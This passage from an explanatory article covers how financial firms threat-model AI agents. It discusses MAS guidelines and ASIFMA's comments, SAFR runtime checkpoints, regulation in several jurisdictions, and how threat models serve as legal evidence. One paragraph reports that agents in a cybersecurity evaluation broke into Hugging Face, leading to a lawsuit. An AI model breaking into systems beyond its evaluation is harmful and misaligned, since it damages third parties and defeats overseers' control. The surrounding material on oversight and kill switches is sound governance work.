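ASIFMA is less convincing when it asks MAS to treat internal tools such as IT helpdesk bots as lower-risk, with minimal obligations. A helpdesk bot that can reset passwords could let an attacker into every other system. The accounts-payable agent is also internal. Elsewhere in its response, ASIFMA says that whether a tool is internal or client-facing shouldn't automatically determine its risk rating, which is a better rule for agents.

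The association also feared that a full inventory entry for every use of AI would be a heavy burden, and proposed complete entries for higher-risk uses and short ones for the rest. Short entries seem fine if each one names the owner and the credentials, which staff need when they have to switch something off. ASIFMA asked whether several agents running on one underlying system need separate entries. They probably do if their permissions differ, because the entry should show what each agent could damage.

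Most member firms wanted the third-party rules to cover only AI that an institution buys, not AI that a supplier uses in its own work. Based on CNA's account, MAS seems to have kept both in scope. An institution can hardly test software it never sees, but it can limit the data and access it gives the supplier, and the Drift thefts showed how important those limits are.

ASIFMA also said that kill switches may not be feasible for some systems, and asked when it would be enough to slow the system, switch to a fallback or shut down only part of it. For the insurer's agent, a partial shutdown is probably the better control. Blocking the agent at the payment service stops its payments within seconds but lets it keep matching invoices for clerks to pay.

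ASIFMA also called it unrealistic to expect institutions to reproduce an AI system's results, and preferred to make the methods auditable. This slightly overstates the difficulty, because Zhao and colleagues could reproduce recorded runs as long as the model stayed the same. An insurer could keep such recordings, but couldn't replay them once the supplier retired the model.

The final guidelines moved towards the industry's position on some points, including timing. The draft gave institutions twelve months to implement everything. ASIFMA asked for a longer or phased timetable, and MAS allowed a second year for life-cycle controls and capability. ASIFMA had also wanted more time for inventories, but these are due in 2027 with the risk management systems. This order makes sense because an institution can't control agents it hasn't listed. It also means that an insurer could have a written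 list of risky agents for up to a year before MAS expects the matching controls.

ASIFMA asked for more guidance on systems in which several agents work together, including how risks grow along a chain of agents. Tan reports that MAS plans to consult the industry in 2027 on what further guidance for agents would be useful. Until then, institutions have to decide for themselves how to apply general expectations to agents.

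### Checks while the agent runs

MAS had already published a more specific white paper, *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR), with banks and financial technology firms in July 2026. It proposes checkpoints that verify and record an agent's action before it happens, according to Xinhua's *Singapore unveils safeguards framework for AI agents in finance* (2026). The voluntary, industry-developed framework sets out how an institution authorises an agent's actions, how human oversight starts, and what the institution records at each decision, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance* (2026).

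For the insurer's agent, a checkpoint could work like this:

1. The agent proposes to pay $8,400 to supplier 118 for a particular invoice.
2. Software outside the model compares the proposal with the agent's mandate. It checks that someone has confirmed the account, that the purchase order covers the amount, and that the hourly cap still has room.
3. The software allows the payment, refuses it, or sends it to a clerk.
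4. It records the proposal, the rule it applied, the result and the clerk's name, if there was one.

This is close to the payment service that the accounts-payable company needed for other reasons. A checkpoint can't block a harmful payment that satisfies every rule, so its value depends on how well the company wrote the mandate. Those rules should come from the threat model. For example, a team that considered lost replies from the bank would add a rule against paying the same invoice twice.

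Firms have tried SAFR in payments and treasury work, wealth management, and preparing material for clients. In its summary of these trials, Rahmat Lim & Partners mentions better efficiency and more consistent compliance reviews, but gives no figures on how many bad actions the checkpoints stopped.

Checks happen before the action because, as MAS points out, agents increasingly act too fast for people to supervise. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally but can't bind them, warned in June that risks from autonomous AI can "materialise at great speed", according to The Business Times' *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026). MAS's planned Know Your Agent protocol would add a check on agents from outside the bank.

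Singapore's institutions also have a handbook with case studies, which a consortium of 24 firms produced in March 2026. It too is voluntary, and it covers agents as well as older kinds of AI, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS launches AI risk management toolkit for financial services sector* (2026).

### Rules in the EU, the US, the UK and Australia

Other places rely mainly on rules that lawmakers and supervisors wrote before agents became common.

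| Rule | Status | What it asks | Part of the threat model that answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Binding law | Who oversees the system, and what does it log? | Approval steps, log design and named owners |
| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | Binding law for financial firms | Which systems and suppliers does each function depend on? | The diagram, with suppliers and credentials |
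| US securities rules on cyber security | Binding for listed companies | Was an incident important to investors, and how does the company manage such risks? | Blast radius, risk register and reports to the board |
| US bank guidance on model risk | Supervisory guidance | Nothing specific about agents | None |
| UK operational resilience rules | Binding for many financial firms | How long could an important service be down? | Stopping time and the plan for working without the agent |
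| Australian standards CPS 230 and CPS 234 | Binding for banks, insurers and pension funds | Can critical operations continue, and which security controls are weak? | Test results and residual risks |

The AI Act's duties for deployers, meaning organisations that use an AI system in their work, depend on what the system is for. Paying companies' invoices isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so most of them wouldn't apply to the accounts-payable agent. Hiring is on the list, so the deployer of the recruiter's CV-scoring system that David C described would have to follow the supplier's instructions, assign trained people to oversee the system, watch for problems, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. A company that builds such a system itself counts as a provider and has to analyse "reasonably foreseeable" risks, which is very nearly a legal duty to write a threat model.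 These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but EU negotiators agreed in May to postpone them to December 2027 for uses such as hiring.

DORA has applied since January 2025. It requires financial firms to map their computer systems and the suppliers behind them, and to reassess the risk after each major change. An insurer that gave an agent a new payment tool would probably have to update its assessment, even though DORA never mentions agents. For a major incident, the firm's first report is due within 24 hours of discovering it. A current diagram would help the firm work out in that time which supplier held which token.

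American listed companies must disclose a cyber security incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted this rule in 2023 and explained that accidental events can count. An agent that mistakenly emailed one supplier's prices to another might therefore cause a reportable incident. Companies must also describe each year how they manage cyber risks and how the board oversees them.

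In April 2026, US bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk with a version that excludes generative and agentic AI. Examiners can still ask a bank about its agents under their general duty to check that banks operate safely, but the bank can't cite the new guidance to show what a good review of an agent contains.

In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority's expectations on model risk define a model broadly enough to include language models. They have applied since 2024 to banks that use their own models to calculate capital. British law lets regulators act against a senior manager who failed to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in their area, and a signed review with conditions is good evidence of such steps. The resilience rules require a firm to show that it can restore an important service in time. An insurer that switches off an agent to protect its own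 money could break this rule if nobody can then pay customers' claims by hand.

Australia's CPS 234 is unusual in requiring banks and insurers to report some security weaknesses before anything has gone wrong. They have ten business days to tell the regulator about a material weakness in their security controls if they don't expect to fix it promptly. For example, an insurer might have to report a threat model's finding that four programs shared a login with access to every supplier's bank details, if replacing that login would take six months.

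### How a review becomes evidence

A regulator may ask to see a review during a routine inspection, and an agency investigating an incident can often compel a company to produce it. In an American lawsuit, the other side can demand relevant documents before trial. These usually include emails, chat messages and drafts, which may reveal more than the final threat model.

Investigators will compare the documents with what the company did. For example, under the accounts-payable register, the company can launch only if the bank can block a leaked key faster. If a thief used the key in March, a record of a successful drill in January would help the company. If the company had launched without repeating the drill, the register would prove that it knew about the weakness and ignored its own condition.

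If a company pays a forged invoice, the real supplier will still want its money, and the two could end up in a dispute over who bears the loss. A US appeals court considered a similar case in 2018, after a car dealer sent about $736,000 to a fraudster who had broken into the seller's email. The court sent the case back for a trial on which side had failed to take ordinary care. The threat model would be an obvious document to request in such a trial.

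American judges sometimes describe ordinary care with a formula from a 1947 case about a runaway barge. A company should take a precaution if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the loss without it, and L the size of the loss. The accounts-payable company's phone calls to suppliers easily pass this test, since they pay for themselves by preventing one fraud in 77 years. A company that wrote down that estimate and then skipped the calls would have done most of the supplier's work for it. If it made the calls and a fraudster still fooled a clerk, the same estimate would support its defence.

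Internal documents are most damaging when they contradict a company's public statements. The SEC sued SolarWinds and its head of security in 2023, quoting internal messages and assessments that described weak security while the company's website claimed strong passwords and access controls. A judge dismissed most of the case in 2024 but let the fraud claim about the website go ahead. The SEC dropped the case in November 2025, so no court decided whether the website statement was fraudulent. A company that tells customers its agent "can't access your data" should check that claim against its own diagram.

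Foreseeability is now central to a lawsuit about agents. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cyber security evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). No court has ruled on the allegations. In a case like this, a threat model that listed such an attack would show that the developer had foreseen it. If none did, the state could argue that a careful developer would have listed it.

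The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, has also subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI for records on incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Axios reports that the agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Both companies develop AI, but the Commission's power over unfair and deceptive practices also covers many companies that only use it. If such a company made promises about its agent, its reviews could show whether it had reason to believe them.

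### The temptation to write less

A written threat model is evidence that a company took care, but also that it knew about the risks. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise the accounts-payable team to discuss the worst risks only in conversation and leave them out of the register.

How much this would help depends on what the other side has to prove. In an ordinary negligence case, it only has to show that a reasonable company would have foreseen the harm. OWASP's lists are public, and banks have warned for years about invoices with new account details, so the accounts-payable company could hardly claim that nobody could have expected one, even if its register left out the threat.

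Actual knowledge matters more for fraud and for punitive damages, which courts award to punish especially bad conduct. The best-known example is a suit over the Ford Pinto. Ford's own crash tests had shown that the car's fuel tank was vulnerable, and the jury heard how little some of the repairs would have cost. The jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages. The judge cut that to $3.5 million, which an appeals court upheld in 1981. The tests hurt Ford because it sold the car without the repairs. Lawyers are right that records of such findings are dangerous, and the remedy is to act on the findings.

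Legal privilege can let a company withhold confidential legal advice, and documents prepared for a lawsuit, from the other side. Companies have tried to extend it to security reports by having a law firm commission them, with mixed results. After a data breach at the retailer Target, a court in 2015 largely protected the work of an investigation team that reported to the company's lawyers, because a separate team was doing the ordinary investigation. Capital One lost a similar argument in 2020. It had hired the same security firm for much the same work before its own breach, and it shared the report with about fifty employees, four regulators and an accountant. An Australian court also refused in 2024 to protect a report on a breach at the telephone company Optus.

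A threat model is even harder to keep privileged than those reports, because the company writes it before any incident to decide whether to launch the agent, and engineers need to read it. The underlying facts aren't privileged either. A lawyer can withhold a memo about liability for a stolen bank key, but an engineer under oath would still have to say how long the bank took to block the key. A company that shows a privileged document to a government agency may also lose the privilege against everyone else, although American banks have an exemption for documents they give to their supervisors.

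Trying to keep documents privileged can make security worse. In *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods used more than sixty interviews with lawyers, investigators, insurers and others to show that lawyers often discourage investigators from writing reports after a breach, or from including recommendations in them. The people repairing the system then learn less about what went wrong. The research concerns breaches that have already happened, but removing the worst findings from a threat model would cause the same problem earlier, because people are unlikely to add controls for threats that were mentioned only in a meeting.

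Leaving risks undocumented can also create legal problems. In the EU, DORA requires financial firms to document their systems and risks. If a Delaware board sets up no reporting at all, shareholders have one of the two grounds for an oversight claim against its directors. Former employees can testify about what they said in meetings, and a jury may wonder why nobody wrote it down. Once a company expects a lawsuit, deleting relevant records can lead to penalties.

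Some laws benefit companies that document their security work. Since 2018, Ohio has given companies a defence against certain data-breach suits if they follow a written security programme based on a recognised standard. A Texas AI law that took effect in January 2026 offers a defence to companies that find their own violations, for example through adversarial testing, and follow a recognised risk framework. Neither defence would cover an ordinary payment to a fraudster. US federal courts don't accept a later safety improvement as proof of earlier negligence, so a company can add a control after an incident without admitting fault. The analysis that led to the new control may still be admissible.

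The safest practice is probably to keep the engineers' threat model factual and complete, and to put legal advice in a separate document for the few people who need it. Every risk in the threat model should have a decision beside it. An engineer who writes "the bank key is a ticking time bomb" has given the company's opponents a quotation without telling the panel much. A better entry would be:

> The bank took five hours to block a leaked key in our drill on 12 January. At $40,000 an hour, a thief could take $200,000 in that time. The agent will not go live until a repeat drill takes 30 minutes or less. The head of IT security is responsible for this.

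An opposing lawyer would have little use for this entry, provided the company really did wait.
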